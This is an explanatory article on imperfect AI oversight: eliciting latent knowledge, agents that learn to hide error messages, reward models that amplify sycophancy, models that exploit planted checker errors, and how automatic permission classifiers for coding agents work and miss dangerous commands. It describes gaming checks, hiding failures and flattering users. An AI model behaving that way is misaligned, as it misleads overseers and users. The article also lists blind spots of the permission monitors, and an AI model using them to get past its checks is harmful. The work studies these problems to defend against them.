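Both the direct translator and the human simulator get the easy cases right. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a long list of what is at each position in space. The direct translator finds the diamond in the list and describes its position in human terms, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the footage and the plan. When people understand what is going on, their conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and training on these cases doesn't favour either one. Their answers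 differ only in cases like the one in the last row of this table.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
| A thief took the diamond and hacked the camera | A diamond | "Yes, it's there" | "No, it's gone" |

More labels of the same kind won't solve the problem, because people would mislabel the hacked camera, and their wrong labels would favour the human simulator. Extra cameras and more attentive people would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on people staying ahead of an AI that is searching for plans to fool them.

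In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes, but also a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward a reporter for giving varied answers, since the human simulator gives the same answer whether or not the thief has taken the diamond. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the footage.

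Another proposal relied on small changes having small effects. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, the screen eventually goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer then suddenly flips from "gone" to "there", while the direct translator's answer stays the same, so perhaps training could penalise sudden flips. The counterexample is a predictor that stores facts in something like sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answer would also have to flip suddenly.

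These worst-case counterexamples show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but they leave open which reporter ordinary training would produce. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using causal diagrams. It describes giving the answers people would judge to be true, instead of honest answers, as a natural but undesirable way for an agent to generalise.

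### Partial observability

Lang and colleagues call it partial observability when evaluators see only part of what an agent did. Their example, a software assistant that hides error messages, is simple enough to work through in full.

An agent has to install a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software that needs the driver. Installing the driver is worth 1 unit. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can install CUDA normally, and any failure will appear in the log, or it can suppress the error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further *r* units.

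The user sees only the log. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the user gives probability *q* to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried to install CUDA. To the user, such a log is worth

(1 − *q*) · 1 + *q* · (1 − 5 − *r*) = 1 − *q*(5 + *r*).

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, *r* is 1, and the user is fairly trusting, with *q* = 0.1. The silent log then seems to be worth 0.4. A failure shown in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is really worth −5. The average values are as follows.

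| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 5.7 |

The best policy shows errors, but training on the user's preferences will select one that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when, compared with the best policy, a policy has a larger average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. The definition doesn't require intent.

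Hiding errors pays off whenever silence looks better than an open failure, which is to say when 1 − *q*(5 + *r*) is greater than −4, or

*q* < 5 / (5 + *r*).

With *r* = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so training favours showing errors only if the user is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

Making users more suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in five. The agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, because openly trying CUDA is worth −1 on average. But to a very suspicious user, with *q* = 0.9, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying CUDA openly still appears to be worth −1, and trying it while hiding errors appears slightly worse. Training therefore selects an agent that openly tries CUDA, even though stopping is better, to avoid looking as if it has hidden something.

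Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it on average, but in doing so achieves a lower true value than the best policy. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They assume that a given course of events always produces the same observations. They then prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

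Li and colleagues restate the trade-off in terms of evaluation error, the amount by which a policy's apparent value exceeds its true value. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true values. In the first version of the CUDA example, hiding errors has 0.5 units less true value than showing them, but it looks better because its evaluation error is 2.7, compared with zero for showing them. It follows that if no two policies' evaluation errors differ by more than 0.1, choosing the policy that looks best loses at most 0.1 units of true value.

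The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who calculates expected values, then chooses with some randomness. Real people don't evaluate this way. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The example is also deliberately small, so it shows how an agent can benefit from hiding errors, but not how often agents will learn to do it.

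### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

When people reward a robot hand for grasping a ball that it isn't holding, their feedback is still useful, because they do want the hand to grasp the ball and are only wrong about whether it has. Lang and Forré therefore propose modelling what evaluators believed had happened and treating their feedback as a judgment of that.

In their theory, an outcome has a set of features *x*, and the evaluator attaches a value *w* to each feature. The true value of the outcome is the weighted sum *w* · *x*. But the feedback is *w* · *x̂*, where *x̂* is the set of features the evaluator *believed* were present. If the developers know *x̂*, they can use the feedback to work out *w*, and then apply *w* to the outcome's actual features.

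This is a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented scores. A reviewer gives 1 point to working code without noticing its security hole. Because the reviewer believed that the code worked and had no hole, the feedback implies that working code is worth 1 point but nothing about the value of a hole. Any value for a hole would fit the feedback, even a positive one, and an agent trained on a positive value would learn to add holes.

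Now the reviewer sees another working piece of code, notices its hole and gives it −9. Since working code is worth 1, a hole must be worth −10. The developers can then correct the earlier code's score from 1 to −9, even though the reviewer never found the hole in it.

For this to work, evaluators have to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, though not every instance, and in varied enough circumstances to separate it from other features. If they only noticed security holes in code that also had syntax errors, their feedback might not show which of the two was the serious problem. This requirement is much weaker than perfect oversight, but evaluators can easily fail to meet it for harms that are very rare or new to them.

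The method also needs another way to find out what really happened. In the example, somebody or something has to detect the hole in the earlier piece of code before the developers can correct its score. They can use what the reviewer believed to determine how bad a hole is, but not to find it.

Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs can leave ambiguity, meaning that different values would have produced exactly the same feedback. For example, when CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the agent can infer from the user's feedback only the average value the user places on the two cases. The agent can't rule out that the user loves successful installations with suppressed errors, so it might still learn to suppress them.

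Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four versions of their software-installation examples, using simulated users whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training didn't find the best policy in any of them. Training that took the users' beliefs into account found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted some ambiguity there. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. The researchers also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small mistake in the model of the user's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values.

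Outside such examples, it isn't clear who would write down the beliefs. Li and colleagues object that somebody must specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can list all the concepts a person uses. They suggest using a large AI model's internal representations instead, because there is evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns in those representations.

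In the simplest version of their proposal, the developers fit weights that predict the reviewers' feedback from the AI model's representation of what the reviewers saw. They then apply those weights to its representation of everything that happened. Suppose reviewers have often refused to approve deleting a folder when they could see that other people were using it. The weights might then also predict a refusal for the "tmp" folder once the model can read the access records, even though the developer who approved the deletion couldn't read them.

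Developers have a harder time correcting for reviewers who see everything but misunderstand it, because they then need a model with the same blind spots as the reviewers. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. A model may be able to imitate a person's answers while its internal representations still contain facts the person would have missed.

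*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to avoid modelling beliefs. The model learns from oversight of varying quality, along with information about how good that oversight is. Once it is deployed, developers ask it to behave as if the oversight were ideal. Nobody can provide examples of ideal oversight, so the method depends on the model correctly extending the pattern from worse oversight to better. If even the best overseers in the training data never notice a certain kind of harm, the model may have no reason to avoid it.

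## What happens to the learned boundary when reviewers are confidently wrong?

Random errors in reviewers' labels tend to average out, but the model learns the systematic ones. Short calculations show where the model then draws its decision boundary and why the usual ways of cleaning up labels often don't help.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that a fraction η of the actions of a certain kind are harmful. Reviewers label each action "harmful" or "safe", but with probability *r* they press the wrong button. A "harmful" label can come from a harmful action labelled correctly or a safe one labelled wrongly, so the share of "harmful" labels is

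(1 − *r*) · η + *r* · (1 − η) = (1 − 2*r*) · η + *r*.

If the true share η is one half, the observed share of "harmful" labels is also one half, whatever the value of *r*. As long as *r* is below one half, the observed share rises with the true share. With *r* = 0.2, actions that are harmful 70% of the time get "harmful" labels 62% of the time, and actions that are harmful 30% of the time get them 38% of the time. Given enough labels, a model that blocks whatever most reviewers would call harmful therefore draws its boundary in the right place.

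Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that a model can still learn the correct boundary when the reviewers' error rate varies from item to item, provided the rate stays below one half for every item and does not depend on whether the item is really harmful. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with more than two categories, but warns that results typically get worse when reviewers mislabel some categories more often than others, which violates the second condition.

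Real training runs can also succeed despite a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistakes in the automatic checkers that reward language models during training. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

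A boundary at 50% makes little sense for rare, serious harms, however. Suppose the developers want to block any kind of action with a true risk above 1%. Menon and colleagues show that a threshold *t* on the true risk corresponds to a threshold of

*t* + *r* · (1 − 2*t*)

on the observed risk. If reviewers press the wrong button 5% of the time, the developers should block at an observed risk of 5.9%. If they block at 1%, they will block everything, because even perfectly safe actions get a "harmful" label 5% of the time.

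They can make this correction only if they know *r*, which may vary. Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 2% of short commands and 10% of long scripts. A threshold of 5.9% then allows short commands with a true risk of up to 4.1% and blocks every long script, including the harmless ones.

Random errors also increase the amount of data the developers need. With perfect labels, 300 examples of an action with a 1% risk give a 95% chance of seeing at least one "harmful" label. If 5% of labels are wrong, the action is labeled "harmful" 5.9% of the time, and a harmless action 5% of the time. The developers need roughly 2,500 examples for that difference to reach twice the standard error.

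### A boundary in the wrong place

Suppose 1,000 items are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and everything above 0.6 is harmful. Reviewers correctly approve everything below 0.6 and refuse everything above 0.8. Items between 0.6 and 0.8 look harmless but aren't, and reviewers approve 90% of them. A model trained on these labels approves whatever it expects most reviewers to approve.

| Position on the scale | Items | Truly harmful | Reviewers approve | Model approves |
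|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns a boundary at 0.8 instead of 0.6. The reviewers let through 180 of the 400 harmful items, a false-negative rate of 45%. The model lets through 200, or 50%, because it doesn't reproduce the reviewers' 20 correct refusals in the middle band. Goldberg's models of psychologists did better than the psychologists because they were more consistent, but here consistency makes the model worse, because the reviewers caught harmful items in the middle band only when they departed from their usual judgment.

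The developers wouldn't notice this by testing the model on more of the same labels. The model agrees with 98% of the reviewers' decisions, while a perfect harm predictor, with its boundary at 0.6, would agree with only 82%. Developers who chose between the two by agreement with reviewers would therefore pick the one that predicts harm less accurately.

Im and Grigas (2023) give a general version of this limit in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. When errors depend on the item and its true label, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below a level proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. A better guarantee requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

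But reviewers in the example still refuse 10% of the items in the middle band and none of the items below it, so a model that outputs probabilities will predict 90% approval for the middle band and 100% for the items below. Menon and colleagues prove that labels can still be used to rank items correctly if errors are concentrated near the true boundary and some further conditions hold, as they do in this example. If the developers required a predicted approval of at least 95%, the model would block the whole middle band.

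The labels give no reason to set the approval threshold at 95%, and doing so could block many harmless items. Suppose reviewers refused 10% of the 200 harmful items, and also 10% of the harmless items between 0.4 and 0.6 because those look alarming. The model would predict 90% approval for both groups, so a 95% threshold would block 200 harmless items along with the 200 harmful ones.

### Votes, confidence and filters

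The obvious remedy for unreliable reviewers is to ask several of them and take the majority verdict. This works if each is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. If each has a probability *p* of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If each reviewer catches a harmful item with probability *p* = 0.4, a majority of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so adding votes makes the verdict worse. The loss is larger in the middle band, where *p* is 0.1. Of the 200 harmful items there, a single reviewer per item catches 20 on average, a majority of three catches between five and six, and a majority of five catches fewer than two.

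Judges who are usually right can still share mistakes, as the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate on one dataset, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

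Another remedy is to give more weight to confident reviewers, which helps only if the people who are right are also more confident. Suppose six of ten reviewers approve a harmful action with 90% confidence and four refuse it with 80% confidence. Weighting by confidence raises the share for approval from 60% to 63%. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes, and they were about as confident as those who correctly said no. (Training an AI on people's ratings can even make its evaluators more confident in wrong answers.)

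A model that learns from its own consensus has the same problem. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) analyses training in which a language model answers a question many times and rewards the most common answer. If 70% of the attempts give the same wrong answer and 20% give the right one, 90% of the rewards are wrong, because the model rewards the 70% and withholds a reward from the 20%. The share of wrong rewards grows as the wrong consensus gets stronger.

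Some developers also clean their data by dropping labels that disagree with the majority, assuming they are mistakes. In the middle band, this removes all 20 refusals, which were the only correct labels. The model's predicted approval for the harmful items there rises from 90% to 100%, the same as for the safe ones. The stricter 95% threshold would have caught the harmful items before the cleaning but can't afterwards.

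### Why a reward model can't tell which side is right

When a reward model learns from comparisons between two answers, the standard method is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Solving for the difference gives ln(P / (1 − P)). If 90% of reviewers prefer A, the fitted difference is ln 9, or about 2.2 points in A's favour. This depends only on the reviewers' preferences, so it is the same whether A politely corrects a user's false belief or politely confirms it.

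Training then amplifies the gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the usual objective, which rewards high scores but penalises a model for straying from its original behaviour. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where a larger β means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model originally confirms the false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and confirming scores 2.2 points higher than correcting. After training, it will confirm the belief 69% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 2.

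*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose temporary state shifts their preference for one answer from 50% to 53%. That is a change of only 0.12 in log-odds, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, it gives one style of answer a steady advantage.

A few cases in which reviewers almost unanimously recognise an error can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it, because the strength of preferences matters as well as their direction. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds, not on how many comparisons each side wins. Suppose reviewers prefer the flattering answer over the correction 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. The flattering answers win most comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09),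 so the learned reward favours correction.

To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then made a language model agree more often on these prompts and less often on the others. This confirms that optimisation amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly. It is weaker evidence that reviewers' bias caused the preference, because the researchers measured the reward models and not the original reviewers.

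### Do models copy their teachers' mistakes?

The calculations above assume that a model fits its labels perfectly, but real models don't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The strong models often became more accurate than the weak ones that labeled their data. They could also learn to imitate the weak models' mistakes, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that reinforces a strong model's confident answers, even when they contradict the labels. This improved results on most of the 22 language tasks.

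A student model with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and end up at 75%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes this to complementary knowledge, where the student already gets some things right that the teacher gets wrong. This explanation is much less encouraging if the student and teacher make the same mistakes, as human reviewers and an AI trained on human writing might.

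Li and Cai (2026) find in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a simplified student, which learns linearly and minimises squared error, inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. If reviewers approve more deletions on Friday afternoons and the student's inputs don't include the time, that error averages out. If they approve deletions of any folder called "tmp" and the inputs include the folder's name, the student will learn the error. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The reviewers' error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from them.

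A more capable student has less error of its own but may be able to represent more of its teachers' errors. Longer training can also undo some of the student's filtering of those errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training the strong model for too long, because it will start to overfit the weak labels. The paper's theoretical bounds also imply that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated.

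Reward models don't copy every label either. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a public reward model trained on 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier version, which hadn't seen these comparisons, agreed with the human choice on 57% of the pairs. After training, agreement rose to 74%, so the model still preferred the rejected answer on 26%. On 8% of all pairs, it had agreed with the humans before training and disagreed afterwards.

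Revel and colleagues then asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them throughout, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed throughout. The reward model may have been resisting bad labels, or the two models may share a mistaken idea of what is helpful. GPT-4 Turbo also had no preference in 73% of the pairs, and some of its labels changed when the researchers used a different language model. *SEAL* shows that reward models can depart from their labels, but without independent evidence of harm it can't establish that those departures are correct.

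### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can get around this problem by planting the errors themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) planted errors in the human preference labels used to train two reward models of different sizes. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss.

Which labels Wu reversed mattered much more. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference left the learned signal largely intact, but reversing the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing the close calls changed the preferred answer on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong at random (44%). This is worrying because reviewers probably make most of their mistakes on close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling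 from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement in preference data.

Wu also tested whether people notice when a label isn't theirs. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices on a separate page. In four trials per participant, that page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. One praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. Ordinary labelling doesn't involve such swaps, so 91% isn't an error rate for training data. But the result suggests that a reviewer's fluent explanation is weak evidence that the label is right, or even that the reviewer holds that opinion.

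Planted errors do the most damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do decimal arithmetic with a checker whose only errors were ones the researchers had added. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also only slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

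According to the figures in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy when the checker accepted all answers containing the word "Certainly", even wrong ones. With a correct checker, it reached 85.6%. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% as the model began to write code that looked like Python, followed by made-up output. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, since a model could collapse even if hardly any of its early answers contained the trigger.

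In the example with 1,000 items, 200 harmful ones lie in the band where reviewers are wrong. If an agent trains against the learned boundary and the harmful items in that band score well, it may produce more and more of them, increasing the harm even though the boundary hasn't moved. Gupta and Joshi report that models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, so somewhat inconsistent reviewers may be harder to exploit than consistently wrong ones.

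### Estimating who is reliable

Repairing the learned boundary requires information beyond the majority's verdict. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 uses the pattern of agreement between reviewers. It starts with initial estimates of the true labels, for example from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake. It then updates the label estimates, giving more weight to reviewers with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

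Weighting each verdict by the reviewer's accuracy can correct a careless majority. Suppose harm and safety are equally likely, one reviewer is right 90% of the time, and five others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The good reviewer's verdict shifts the log-odds by ln 9, or about 2.2, while each weak reviewer's verdict shifts them by ln 1.5, or about 0.4. If the good reviewer refuses an action and all five others approve it, the approvals add up to only about 2.0, so the combined verdict slightly favours refusal.

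The method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. When reviewers share a misconception, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy and lowers the estimate for anyone who disagrees. The few reviewers who spot the harm in the middle band would therefore look unreliable. The observed votes would also be the same if every true label were the opposite and every reviewer were wrong as often as they had seemed right, so to choose between the two cases, the method has to assume that reviewers are mostly right.

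In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the method made the panel slightly worse on one dataset (70.7% accuracy, against 72.0% for a majority vote) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). At best it recovered about a tenth of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, did little better than a plain vote.

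Li and Cai explain why disagreement among reviewers can't reveal an error they share. Suppose three reviewers estimate the risk of an action at 20%, 30% and 40%. If the true risk is 30%, they are off by −10, 0 and +10 points. If it is 80%, they are off by −60, −50 and −40. The reviewers disagree by the same amount in both cases, and no weighted average of their estimates can exceed 40%.

### Asking what others will say

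Prelec and colleagues used a method called the "surprisingly popular" vote to get more information from the same people. They asked each person for an answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted.

In the Philadelphia example, people who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg expected to be in the minority, because they could guess what others would think. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore too high, which made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

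Suppose that 10% of reviewers refuse to empty a "tmp" folder because they know other teams sometimes keep results in such folders. They expect 15% of reviewers to refuse, while the other 90% expect only 2% to. The average prediction is 3.3%, so an actual rate of 10% makes refusal surprisingly popular. If the 10% had merely pressed the wrong button, and everyone knew how often that happens, the average prediction would also be about 10% and refusal would not be surprisingly popular.

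Across 490 questions, including state capitals, the prices of artworks and photographs of skin lesions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which the researchers had measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The improvement ranged from 14% on general knowledge questions to 48% on state capitals.

The method's guarantee holds for ideal respondents who reason correctly from their evidence, and it covers only the best answer that the evidence supports. If nobody on the panel knows what other teams keep in the folder, there is no informed minority to find. The method also requires a panel and a second question for each item, so it suits occasional difficult cases better than thousands of permission requests a day.

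### A small set of trusted labels

Labels based on an expert's investigation of an item, or on what happened after someone approved it, can reveal an error that every reviewer shares. How much these labels help depends on how developers use them.

Suppose experts check 100 random items from the example and the developers put the corrected labels back in the training data. About 20 of those items will be in the middle band, and the experts will mark all 20 as harmful. Reviewers will have refused about 18 of the band's other 180 items, so about 38 of its 200 items will now be labeled harmful. That is only 19%, so the boundary doesn't move.

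The same 100 checks are more useful for measuring the reviewers' error. Reviewers refused 220 of the 1,000 items, which suggests a harm rate of 22%. The experts will find about 18 wrong approvals among the 100, so the corrected estimate is 22% + 18% = 40%, which is right on average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *ABC-Align* (2026) applies it to training models with a biased teacher. One of its tests uses artificial data in which the teacher's values differ from the true ones in one fixed direction. An error that affects only a few unusual kinds of action is probably harder to estimate.

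The developers can fix the boundary itself by using the model's ranking, which divides the items into three groups with predicted refusal rates of 0%, 10% and 100%. If experts check ten items from each group, they will find that none in the first group are harmful and all in the other two are. With these 30 expert labels, the developers can correct an error that thousands of ordinary labels could not, by blocking everything in the second group.

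This works so well because the harm is common and the ranking is correct. Ten safe results in the first group are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 26%. If only 40 of 4,900 approved actions are harmful, as in an earlier example, finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 370 random checks. If reviewers treat some safe and some harmful items identically, the experts have to provide enough labels to teach the model a new distinction, which takes more labels than moving a threshold.

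Developers can reduce the amount of checking needed by choosing which answers to check. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which people give extra feedback on the answers about which a language model and its reward model disagree most. The method puts the reward and the language model's probability for each answer on a common scale, then measures the difference. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals because its training data had not covered environmental damage. The language model assigned the answer a low probability, so the method flagged it for a person to check. The extra labels improved results on two alignment tasks.

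Liu and colleagues treat agreement between the original language model and the reward model as low-risk because they assume the language model is mostly trustworthy. This misses cases where both are confidently wrong. If both have learned that "tmp" means disposable, they won't disagree and nobody will check. Experts therefore have to label some randomly chosen items, including ones that every model and reviewer approves.

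## What do automatic permission checks for coding agents show?

Because coding agents can delete files, install software and change shared systems, many must ask the user before running a risky command. Salerno and colleagues point out that the developer then has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task. Some developers face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, and many stop reading them. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second AI model that answers in the user's place. Tests of these models, and of the people they replace, measure how far what gets approved can differ from what is safe.

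This loss of attention, known as approval fatigue, appears in users' settings as well as in how they respond to prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

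*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed decision.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

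Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, but auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost anything.
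2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a language model with written instructions. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage gets the same input and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

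The instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, with some exceptions. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Under these rules, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and left out the output because it might contain malicious instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

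Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. After changes of this kind, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

According to the launch documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier checks whether an action "matches what you asked for". This tests authorisation, but most of the blocking rules are about harm, so the classifier estimates a mixture of the two. It follows written criteria instead of copying users' approval clicks.

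### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex lets the agent work without asking inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. A second agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as to reach a blocked website. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

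The reviewer weighs risk against the user's authorisation. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a third-party guide, it always denies actions rated "critical", the highest of its four risk levels, even if the user authorised them. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows it.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer can read command output and the agent's visible messages. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. According to OpenAI, the reviewer considers this approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

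### How well people review permission requests

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests reflexive clicking, but it doesn't show how much danger gets through. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. (Planting known items is also a general way to test overseers.)

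The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. This matters for auto mode's last step, which hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, often late in a long session. A user might pay more attention to a prompt that follows several blocks, but the study didn't test this.

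The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful. The comparison also doesn't show how many harmless commands each side would have stopped, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, these limitations seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the finding gives little reason to expect warnings alone to help.

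Reviews of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The study did not measure code quality directly, so approval may have risen because the agents' code improved. The researchers think the drop in comments suggests habituation, but reviewers would also comment less on better code.

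### What a model would learn from these clicks

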